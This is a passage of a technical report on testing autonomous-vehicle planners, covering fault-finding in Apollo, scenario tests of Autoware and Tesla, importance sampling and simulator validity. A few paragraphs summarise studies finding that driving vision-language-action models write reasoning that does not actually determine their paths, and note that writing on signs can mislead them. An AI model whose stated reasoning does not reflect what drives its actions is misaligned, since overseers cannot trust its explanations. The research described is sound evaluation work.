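Testers can use the structure of a planner written as ordinary code to look for faults. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo. Apollo's planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 types, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, each with its own sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible changes from one type to another and could test 30 of them. They combined these with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle. A search algorithm then varied that vehicle's position and speed, keeping the variations that brought the car closest to trouble.

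In 20,635 simulated tests the car behaved hazardously 520 times, and Kim and colleagues traced these cases to 15 causes. They fixed four of the causes and saw no side effects. Causes that always led to a collision account for only 22 of the 520 cases, and causes that led to either a collision or a stuck car account for another 91. In the other 407 the car got stuck or failed its task, including 54 in which it didn't carry out an emergency stop.

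The causes are specific enough to repair. In one case, Apollo would change lanes only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart (the 3.5-metre lane width on the map plus a 0.3-metre allowance). The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the car never changed lane and gave no warning. In another, Apollo stopped at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the stop-sign steps could remove it. If the car replanned its route after its nose had crossed the line, the planner switched to lane following and the wall stayed permanently. In a third, the car detected a stopped vehicle 20 metres ahead and needed about 6.5 metres to stop, but it hit the vehicle because the software that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking.

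A random search found 40% as many distinct faults as SafePlanner in the same nine hours. The tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decision outcomes in the code being tested, so more faults may remain. They included no pedestrians and at most one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction as the car. The 2.5% rate of hazardous behaviour is a poor guide to ordinary driving, because the algorithm deliberately searched for hazardous situations.

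### End-to-end and vision-language planners

A neural network has no separate branch of code for stop signs that tests could cover, so this method doesn't carry over to learned planners. There is also no object list to replace, so testers have to change the images instead, for example by erasing a pedestrian from a recording and checking whether the car still slows. Reference-driver tests still work because they use only the car's movements.

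Some newer end-to-end models seem to offer a way round this. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning (for example, that it will slow for a pedestrian) and then produces a path. If the path follows from the text, a tester can read why the car acted as it did. A model that can read text in camera images can also be misled by writing on a sign, a risk that belongs in the tampering tests.

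Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path follows from the model's text. They rewrote the model's stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless rewording. They compared this with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the original path ended on the side the model had stated.

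| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | About zero | Too few scenes |

The two Alpamayo models went the way they had stated about half the time, no better than chance. The measure may underrate them, because a car that nudges left round a truck and returns to its lane, or does so on a right-hand bend, can finish on the right. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text 93% of the time, yet rewriting the text barely moved the path. The images or the route instructions probably determine both, so a tester who only checked that they matched would have wrongly concluded that the text determines the path.

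Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that a model can write consistent reasoning and still compute its path in a way that bypasses that reasoning. They compared 200 responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent. It responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model when they altered scenes to include rare events. That is a useful gain in driving, but consistent text still doesn't prove what caused the action, so a tester should treat the text as one more output to check.

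### A separate check that can veto the planner

Since nobody can fully inspect a learned planner, some designs add a simple checker that can overrule it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one built on RSS. The complex planner drives while a decision module monitors the RSS condition. If the condition fails, the module hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and it returns control once the condition holds with some margin. Engineers then need to prove only the decision module and the simple controller correct, whatever the planner proposes. *Vision Zero* (2019) calls RSS a "safety seal" on the planner's decisions, although the RSS guarantee holds only if all road users follow the rules.

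The response time in the formula must include the checker's delay. In the earlier example, another tenth of a second adds 3.2 metres to the minimum gap. The checker can also intervene too often. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, a checker that brakes at 4 metres per second squared until the gap is safe slows the car to about 56 km/h in just over a second. Easing off might have been enough, and the braking could cause a rear-end collision if a lorry is close behind.

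Testers can measure both kinds of error. They can feed the checker paths that would cause a crash and count how many it lets through. If it stops all of 10,000 varied bad paths, the rule of three from the mileage calculation gives 95% confidence that it would miss fewer than 3 in 10,000 paths of that kind. They can also run the checker on recordings of ordinary driving and count how often it brakes unnecessarily.

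Those tests can still overstate the protection if the checker uses the planner's object list, because both will miss any pedestrian absent from it. A checker for a pure end-to-end planner needs its own detector anyway, which costs more but makes shared errors less likely. Even then, the checker covers only the hazards that someone has written a rule for, so a following-distance rule would not have kept Waymo's car out of the flood.

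## Testing in defined scenarios

Testers put the whole vehicle into traffic situations they have described in advance, called scenarios, and count the failures. These tests can show how a car behaves when a child runs out or an oncoming driver drifts across the centre line, which a rule about following distance can't. The count depends on which situations the testers think of and which crashes they blame on the car.

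### From a sentence to a runnable case

Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, describe four levels of detail, which they trace to PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving. Here is a cut-in at each level, with invented values:

| Level | Contents | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in plain language | A car in the next lane moves in just ahead of the autonomous vehicle |
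| Abstract | Conditions that software can check | The other car starts in the neighbouring lane and ends in the same lane, ahead |
| Logical | A range for each value | Gap of 0 to 40 metres; other car 0 to 10 metres per second slower |
| Concrete | One number for each value | Gap of 6 metres; other car 3 metres per second slower |

Dividing those ranges into steps of 1 metre and 1 metre per second gives 451 concrete cases. Testing each case at five speeds for the autonomous vehicle, on wet and dry roads, and by day and night raises the total to 9,020. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) explains that PEGASUS also divides the surroundings into six layers, from road geometry to weather. These layers help testers remember to vary more than the other car.

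Bartocci and colleagues wrote software that turns an abstract scenario into concrete ones. It searches for a sequence of moves that fits the description, plans a drivable path for each vehicle, and discards any simulated run that breaks the conditions. The last step matters because a car under test chooses its own speed. If it slows early, a cut-in specified at 6 metres may happen at 12, and without the check the tester would record a pass for a case that never took place.

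ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing in defined scenarios, and Liu and colleagues link this framework to ISO 21448. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that ISO 21448 requires a maker to show that the car handles known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. A list of scenarios directly addresses only the known ones.

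### Where scenarios come from

Recorded traffic shows which values are realistic and how common they are. For their cut-in scenario, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded drives. Few were dangerous, with drivers braking harder than 4.41 metres per second squared in only about 1%, or roughly 120.

Crash records contain more dangerous moments but fewer details. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, sampled 100 of the 2,538 cases in a US government crash database and had a language model generate a scenario from each case's written summary and sketch. In the 50 scenarios they compared with handwritten versions, the model got all the weather and road details right, as well as 97% of the vehicles' positions and movements and 98% of the traffic violations.

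Crash reports often omit speeds, and the software that turns them into tests then assumes 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It can generate thousands of variations of each crash, but their speeds stay close to the assumed value, for example from 8 to 12 metres per second. A crash that happened at 90 km/h could therefore yield 2,000 tests that are all far too slow.

Experts can also derive scenarios from a hazard analysis. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, described hazards in plain language and had a language model write the simulation code. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had no syntax errors and 91.5% matched the description. Mismatches can be hard to notice. For example, if the code makes a pedestrian start walking two seconds too late, the car passes the test without having to brake.

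Hodge and colleagues reduce such errors by having a second language model criticise each scenario before it runs. Their software then uses the simulation results to decide whether to explore similar cases or try different ones. They tested the method on obstacle layouts, so it is unclear how well it would work in traffic.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A generated scenario can make a crash unavoidable. If a car swerves in two metres ahead at a much lower speed, testers learn little about the system from the resulting crash. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by calculating how hard the car under test would have to brake to avoid a collision, then comparing that with how hard people braked in the recorded cut-ins. If the car brakes immediately and steadily, the required deceleration is roughly the speed difference squared, divided by twice the gap.

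| Risk level | Braking required (m/s²) | Share of recorded drivers who braked this hard | Example: gap and speed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | 20% | 6 m, 1 m/s |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 70% | 6 m, 3 m/s |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 9% | 2 m, 3 m/s |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1% | 2 m, 4.5 m/s |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Almost none | 2 m, 6 m/s |

The upper limit is what tyres can deliver on a dry road. Liu and colleagues drop the trivial and infeasible cases and sample the high-risk ones most densely.

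Like Waymo's comparison with its reference driver, this method takes the car's speed as given. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 5 metres per second needs to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, so the case is low-risk. A car travelling at 13 metres per second needs to brake at 8.45 metres per second squared, so the tester drops the case and the faster car avoids a test it would fail.

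A physical limit also doesn't show whether a careful person could have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore blame the system only if a "careful and competent driver" would have avoided it. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. To check whether such a driver would have avoided a simulated crash, software replays the scene with the other vehicle's movement unchanged and a model of the driver controlling the speed of the car under test.

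Xiao and colleagues trained a program to steer other vehicles into conflict with the car under test. The reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes this program caused, compared with 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for three earlier crash-generating programs. A maker using the 7.3% program would mostly collect crashes that a careful driver would also have had.

The result depends on the reference model, though. Of the same crashes, 79.7% were avoidable under a Japanese driver model and 97.1% under RSS, but only 73.8% were avoidable under all three models. A maker could choose the model that classifies the most crashes as unavoidable, so testers should set the model beforehand. All three models brake but never steer, which partly explains why the main figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. The study included no pedestrians or cyclists.

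### The Behavioral Competency Test

Liu and colleagues used their risk levels in the Behavioral Competency Test, which they compare to a human driving test. It checks 14 abilities, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. They applied it to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. They ran 783 cases three times each, and a single collision in any run meant failing that ability. Autoware passed 6 of the 14:

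| Ability | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 | 78.8% |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 109 of 153 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a car turning left across its path | 99 | 165 of 297 | 55.6% |
| Respond to a car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 | 45.9% |
| Turn right | 37 | 36 of 111 | 32.4% |
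| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 | 6.7% |
| Respond to a car turning right | 72 | 6 of 216 | 2.8% |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 7 of 273 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0 of 108 | 0% |
| Follow a car | 40 | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0 of 108 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 | 0% |
| Respond to a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 | 0% |
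| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0 of 120 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so perception errors did not contribute to these crashes. A complete car would also have detection errors.

The pedestrian result is the most worrying. Autoware was driving at only 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and in some of the collisions the pedestrian stepped out more than 20 metres ahead. A car that takes a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about 8 metres. Autoware started braking between 1 and 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian set off, and usually too gently. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, it passed before the pedestrian reached its path. At a marked crosswalk, it reacted within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness with people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

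Autoware never steered away from an oncoming car in any of the 153 runs. In 24 of the 44 runs without a collision, the test ended before the two cars met. Excluding those 24 runs raises the collision rate from 71% to 84%.

The left-turn rate probably makes Autoware look worse than it is. In 63 of the 165 collisions, the other car began turning when Autoware was at most 1.3 metres from the point where their paths crossed, or already past it. Braking couldn't have prevented those crashes. They presumably counted as avoidable because the test also counts accelerating as a way to escape, though few careful drivers would have done so in time.

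Autoware could pass a scenario without driving well. It overreacted in 81% of cut-in runs. When following another car at a steady speed, it typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind, while Liu and colleagues treat 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. At the crosswalk, it often waited five seconds or more after the pedestrian had cleared its path. Such caution might cause a rear-end crash, but the test can't record one because each scenario contains only one other road user.

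Autoware sometimes passed too close to a stopped car, with as little as 24 centimetres to spare. When a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware left a dangerously small gap in about half the runs. Reporting only that there were no collisions would hide both problems, so testers should also report margins.

Three runs per case is also a small number. If a car fails a particular case one time in ten, a tester has only a 27% chance of seeing the failure in three runs, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance.

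### What coverage figures rest on

Liu and colleagues present a pass as certifying an ability with 95% confidence. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, within a neighbourhood that shrinks as the case gets harder, and they choose enough cases for the neighbourhoods to cover the range. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Unlike the 95% in the mileage rule, their figure therefore depends on an assumption about how smoothly the car's behaviour changes, which they didn't measure. If the 36 cut-in cases had been random draws, passing them all would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails fewer than about 8% of such cases.

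Their own results give reasons to doubt the assumption, because they show that a pass in a hard case is weak evidence about an easier one. In one case with a right-turning car, Autoware hit the other car without braking when the time to collision started at 1.25 seconds, but braked and missed it at 1.26 to 1.28 seconds. Autoware also hit the pedestrian away from the crosswalk less often in high-risk runs (73%) than in medium-risk runs (89%), because in some high-risk runs it got past the pedestrian first.

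Other coverage figures can mislead more. Chandra Shekar and Arab report covering 100% of their parameter space with just over 1,000 pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. They used 7 car speeds, 5 walking or cycling speeds, 8 angles, 9 distances and 6 timings, and counted a value as covered once any test had used it, so nine well-chosen tests would be enough to reach 100%. These values can be combined in 15,120 ways, and 1,000 scenarios cover at most about 7% of them. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they identified as critical, which is more informative but depends on having identified the right ones.

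Mühlenstädt and Bause note that most coverage arguments treat each factor separately, or at most two or three together. They propose describing each moment of traffic as a graph, in which road users are points and links show who is following, beside or opposite whom. A tester could then search recorded traffic for arrangements that no test contains. This should reveal missing arrangements of vehicles, but not a missing kind of behaviour, such as a police officer waving a car through a red light, unless someone adds that behaviour to the graph.

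Liu and colleagues chose abilities that match crash types making up 63.3% of reported crashes in one Michigan county. More than a third of those crashes fall outside these types, and matching a type doesn't mean covering every way it can happen.

Testers can't make such a list complete, because they can't count the scenarios they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often those scenarios occur. Suppose the last 10,000 encounters recorded on the road all fit a scenario already on the list. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new encounters, or 300 in a million, are of an unlisted kind, with 95% confidence. This estimate holds only for the roads and seasons in the recordings. Simulated traffic can also produce unlisted situations, which is one purpose of the same team's crash-rate test.

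### How companies test, and what a track adds

Companies don't appear to have solved the coverage problem either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. None reported an established way of deciding when a set of scenarios is broad or realistic enough. They decide when to stop testing based on requirements, coverage measures, mileage and engineering experience, and two said that time and resources also limit how much they test. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts.

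The companies use simulation for large numbers of cases and for dangerous ones, then add the real computers and sensors, then test complete vehicles on tracks and public roads. The order isn't fixed, and they may return to simulation when the software changes. One engineer said that a model can behave differently after conversion to run on the car's smaller computer, so the converted version may fail tests that the development version passed. Another described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that nobody can reproduce. The participants knew of no general remedy.

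A test track adds things the Autoware simulation left out, such as real sensors, tyres, brakes and delays. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving at Mcity. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. Precise satellite positioning on both vehicles let each platform start moving when the gap and speed matched the planned case. The testers needed no access to Tesla's software, so an independent body could run the same kind of test on any car on sale.

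Testers ran five cases with a car turning left across the Tesla's path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten, at about 20 mph. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, five passes in one scenario would rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Running enough track tests to lower that figure much would be too expensive, so track time is better spent repeating cases that the car only just passed in simulation. If the car stops with 2 metres to spare in the simulator but only half a metre on the track, the other simulated passes need checking too.

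## Estimating crash rates in simulation

Passing every listed scenario doesn't establish a car's crash rate, because scenario tests ignore how often each situation occurs. Measuring the rate on the road takes the enormous distances given by the mileage rule. Simulated miles are cheaper and hurt nobody, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as in real traffic, so nearly all the computing time is spent on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this waste by making dangerous behaviour common in the simulation, then weighting each crash by the ratio of the behaviour's probability in real traffic to its probability in the simulation.

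### A worked example

Suppose another driver swerves across the car's lane in 1 of every 100,000 simulated episodes, and the car crashes in 20% of those episodes and in no others. Its true rate is 2 crashes per million episodes. Now suppose the tester makes the swerve happen in 10% of episodes. That is 10,000 times too often, so each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. (The figures are invented.)

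| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50 million | 4,900 |
| Swerves | 500 | 490 |
| Crashes | 100 | 98 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated crashes per million episodes | 2 | 2 |

Both estimates have a standard error of 10%. When every crash has the same weight, the number of episodes needed is

n = (w/p − 1) / e²

where w is the weight, p the true crash rate and e the standard error as a fraction of the rate. With w at 1/10,000, p at 2 in a million and e at 0.1, that gives (50 − 1) / 0.01, or 4,900.

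The weight is the manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test, so the tester has to know the natural probability. If drivers really swerve in 1 of 50,000 episodes, the true rate is 4 per million, but the test's estimate will still be 2 per million however long it runs. The 10% standard error covers only chance variation between runs. A data set of a million recorded episodes would contain about ten swerves, enough to estimate their frequency only to within about 30%, and that uncertainty carries over to the estimated crash rate.

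### Crashes the sampler leaves out

Putting the swerve in every episode would cut the number of episodes needed to 400, but then no other kind of crash could occur. Suppose drivers also run a red light in front of the car in 1 of 200,000 episodes, and the car crashes in 40% of those. This adds 2 crashes per million episodes, so the true rate is 4 per million. If the sampler never produces a red-light runner, the estimate stays at 2.

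Leaving red-light running at its natural frequency helps less than it seems to. A test of 4,900 episodes has less than a 1% chance of containing a crash caused by red-light running, so more than 99 testers in 100 would report about 2 crashes per million, with a standard error of about 10%. The rare tester who saw one such crash would give it a weight of about 1.1 and report nearly 230 per million. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over all testers is correct, but almost every individual report is about half the true rate.

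A tester should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from the few crashes with the largest weights. If one crash contributes most of it, the sampler probably draws that kind of crash too rarely. This check can't detect kinds of crash that never appear in the sample, so it also helps to repeat the test with a different sampler.

### Learning which manoeuvres to make common

Real traffic contains far more dangerous manoeuvres than anyone could list by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, which vehicle, and with what probability. An episode's weight is the product of the natural probability divided by the test probability at every step. All other vehicles, and the chosen one at other moments, behave naturally, so those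 steps contribute a ratio of 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this problem because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments and joins the rest together. In a preliminary task, where the goal was to make a simulated car crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while ordinary training made no progress.

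Feng and colleagues then tested a simple driving model on 400-metre stretches of a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives in the hostile traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic, so crashes in the hostile traffic had to be weighted by about 1/20,000 on average. Reaching the same precision took 91,000 drives in the hostile traffic instead of 190 million in natural traffic. The weighted estimate agreed with the natural-traffic estimate, but 234 million natural drives at that rate contain only about 37 crashes, so the natural-traffic estimate has a standard error of about 16%.

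One training method produced the underestimate described above. The network gathered training data using its own current choices, and crashes in the hostile traffic became steadily more frequent, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. Gathering the data with a fixed set of choices solved the problem. The sampler trained the first way caused more crashes, so comparing the two samplers by crash count would have favored the wrong one.

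### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driving Intelligence Test, from much the same Michigan group, applies importance sampling to whole trips through a simulated town. It complements the Behavioral Competency Test, which uses defined scenarios. Liu and colleagues began with simulated drivers whose actions follow probabilities learned from recorded driving. These drivers hardly ever crash, so they added human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts at roundabouts.

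The researchers then adjusted the probability of each kind of error until the mix of crash types matched real records. In each round, an algorithm could at most halve or double a probability, and the researchers then reran the simulation. The final simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the error rates to crash data. A stronger check would use data not used in the tuning, such as near misses or crashes in another town. Liu and colleagues also had no real measurements to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waits at lights. And we can learn little from crashes between human drivers about how people behave around an autonomous car. Autoware keeps an unusually long gap behind the car in front, and real drivers would probably cut into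 it more often than one would expect from the recordings.

To choose which vehicle should misbehave, the sampler multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it causes a crash. Because the test treats the car as a black box, the sampler estimates that chance with a model of a human driver in its place. It therefore concentrates on manoeuvres that would endanger a human driver. A manoeuvre that a person would handle easily but the car under test would not, like the red-light runner in the example, is sampled little or no more often than it naturally occurs. The sampler alters the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, so crashes that require two drivers to err together also stay rare.

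Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions, roundabouts and a main road, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison is slightly unfair because the simulation also counts impacts below 5 mph, which people often don't report, but that can't explain a thousandfold difference. Liu and colleagues' 2025 version of the study includes the same figure, so it describes software at least that old.

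The conditions favoured Autoware. The speed limit was 30 mph, it was always daytime with no rain, and the software received the exact positions of all other road users, as in the scenario tests.

Autoware's result is also an easy test of the method, because Autoware crashes so often that plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car that crashed as rarely as the average human driver would need 33 million miles. Importance sampling matters for cars that safe, but the evidence that it works for them comes mostly from the simple driving models that Feng and colleagues used.

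### Faults nobody had listed

The laps also exposed faults that no one had written a scenario for, and Liu and colleagues describe three. In one, another car edged in slightly at a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path around it and then got permanently stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a scenario test could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

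At a larger roundabout where Autoware had the right of way, some drivers were clearly not going to stop, but Autoware did not slow until they were already in its path. This caused several crashes. At a junction, it had a green light to turn left but stopped and blocked the traffic behind it, because its prediction software does not account for traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The developers already knew of this limitation, which is listed in Autoware's manual.

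Two of the three faults left the car stopped in traffic without a crash, so the crash rate doesn't include them. Testers should therefore count blockages separately.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Autoware driving a real Lincoln on the Mcity track among virtual traffic. They again bypassed perception. The car crashed in a variety of ways, which they call consistent with the simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track, so the agreement is hard to judge. They name the sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people as the two main sources of doubt about simulated results.

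### Comparing simulation with real driving

A simulator can give false confidence, when the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, or a false alarm, when it fails in simulation but passes on the road. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both with one small model car on indoor tracks. They tested a modular system that used a depth sensor and an end-to-end system that used a camera. Each drove in reality, in pure simulation, and in two mixtures of them. In one, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the other, it used its real sensors, with virtual objects added to the data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

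| System and place | Reality | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, real sensor data plus virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, familiar room | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, familiar room | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

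The end-to-end system failed on simulated images of the familiar room, probably because it had learned from real camera images of that room. In the new room, the real background seems to have interfered with it, and the simulation left that background out. On an easier layout, both systems succeeded every time in all four set-ups, so agreement on easy cases is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

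To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated car also moved inaccurately (it travelled 30% too far for the same throttle and turned left too tightly), but perception mattered more. This supports Liu and colleagues' choice to bypass perception when comparing planners. It also suggests that a crash rate measured that way can leave out a lot, since here it would have missed all four real failures.

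The modular system failed only four times, all in real runs, which would happen about 4% of the time even if its failure rate were the same in reality and in simulation. Indoor tests with a model car also can't reveal errors in how the simulation represents tyres or rain.

Few researchers compare simulated and real safety outcomes, which matter most. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Of these, 132 compared simulated and real results directly and 107 reported how well sensor data or detections matched. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, and 26 of those gave crash rates. Simulated images that resemble real ones are useful evidence, but they don't show that a car that crashes in simulation would also crash on the road.

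Overall agreement between simulation and track tests can also be misleading. Suppose testers run the same 100 cases in both. The car passes 90 in both, fails 2 in both, fails 4 only in simulation and fails 4 only on the track. The results match in 92% of cases, but the simulation reproduces only 2 of the 6 track failures. Testers should report results for the track failures separately and include enough hard cases to have failures to compare.

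A biased simulator can still be useful if testers know how it errs. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs on-road events with simulations of the same events and uses the pairs to correct the estimate. Suppose a car strays 0.30 metres from the lane centre on average in 1,000 road events, and the simulator gives 0.20 metres for the same events. Over 100,000 similar events, the simulator gives 0.24 metres. The road sample was apparently easier than usual, so the simplest correction adds the difference of 0.04 to the road average, giving 0.34 metres. The simulator's figures are about a third too low, but the error largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

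Pairing real and simulated results narrows the uncertainty more when the two are closely correlated. In one benchmark test in *Sim2Val*, the squared correlation was 0.57. With many extra simulations, that would cut the variance by up to 57%, as if the tester had 2.3 times as much data. The method suits lane-keeping better than crashes, because a good car has almost no real crashes to pair with simulated ones.

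### Generated driving worlds

Testing end-to-end cars in simulation requires simulated camera images, which conventional simulators draw from hand-built 3D models. A newer approach reconstructs scenes from recordings. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times each on a real road, in a plain simulator, and in a simulator with reconstructed images. With reconstructed images, the car's paths were closer to the real ones than in the plain simulator and its steering was stable, though the paper calls these results preliminary.

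A world model is a neural network, trained on video, that generates what the cameras would see next as the car moves. Testers can use it to add a horse or a snowstorm that nobody recorded, but then there may be no recording to check the result against. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that these models mostly learn from human driving, so they are least reliable when the car does something people rarely do. A faulty planner is likely to make the car do such things.

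They compared two public models by commanding manoeuvres and measuring what the generated video showed:

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, where lower is better | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Video showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time the average error stayed within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

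Vista produced more realistic video than Epona but followed commands less well, so a tester who chose the better-looking model would have picked the less accurate one. The last row matters for braking tests because the car in the earlier stopping-distance example takes 3 seconds to stop from 15 metres per second. Vista's path becomes inaccurate well before 3 seconds, and Epona's stays accurate only just long enough. Both models also handled starting and stopping poorly.

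Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones below it. At the first level, the video only has to look realistic. At the second, the scene must respond to the car's actions. At the third, the developer must declare the conditions and length of time for which those responses hold, and the software must refuse anything outside them. At the fourth, testers must be able to tell a fault in the generated world from a fault in the car. At the fifth, results must also predict what happens on the road, and Oefinger and colleagues accept a result as safety evidence only at this level. The order is sensible, although they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the five levels are sufficient.

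Some developers have started to collect the top kind of evidence. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of Xiaomi's driving software, both in its generated world and in real cars. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the versions ranked in the same order in both kinds of test, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because one scale rises as driving improves and the other falls. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the weaker correlation is wide, from about −0.09 to −0.98. The paper also presents the two behaviours as examples. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but it doesn't show how often any of them would crash.

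Even when the images are realistic, simulated road users may also not react to the vehicle being tested. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), they all follow recorded paths, so none can brake to help the planner avoid a crash. Each test starts 1.2 seconds before the critical event, and the planner replans every 0.53 seconds, so it has only two or three chances to respond. Like Waymo's comparison with its reference driver, such a test measures only emergency reactions, so it can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

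Simulation speed is another limit. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates four images a second for each of seven cameras on two graphics processors. A car at 15 metres per second moves 3.75 metres between images, so the simulation has to run slower than real time if the planner needs images more often. Even at four images a second, the 50 million episodes in the earlier example would take almost 16 years on that equipment if each lasted ten seconds, while the 4,900 weighted episodes would take under 14 hours.

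Importance sampling works in a simulation generated by a video model only if the tester knows how likely each dangerous manoeuvre is in real traffic, and the video model doesn't provide that probability. A calibrated traffic model could control the other vehicles and record the importance weights, while the video model renders the scene. Testers would then have to validate both models, because either can be wrong even when the other is accurate.

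## Analysing tampering threats and securing software, networks and data

Importance sampling depends on the natural probability of each dangerous event, but tampering has no natural probability because it is deliberate. Security engineers therefore estimate how hard an attack would be and how much harm it would do. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, sets out the steps of this analysis.

### From an asset to a risk value

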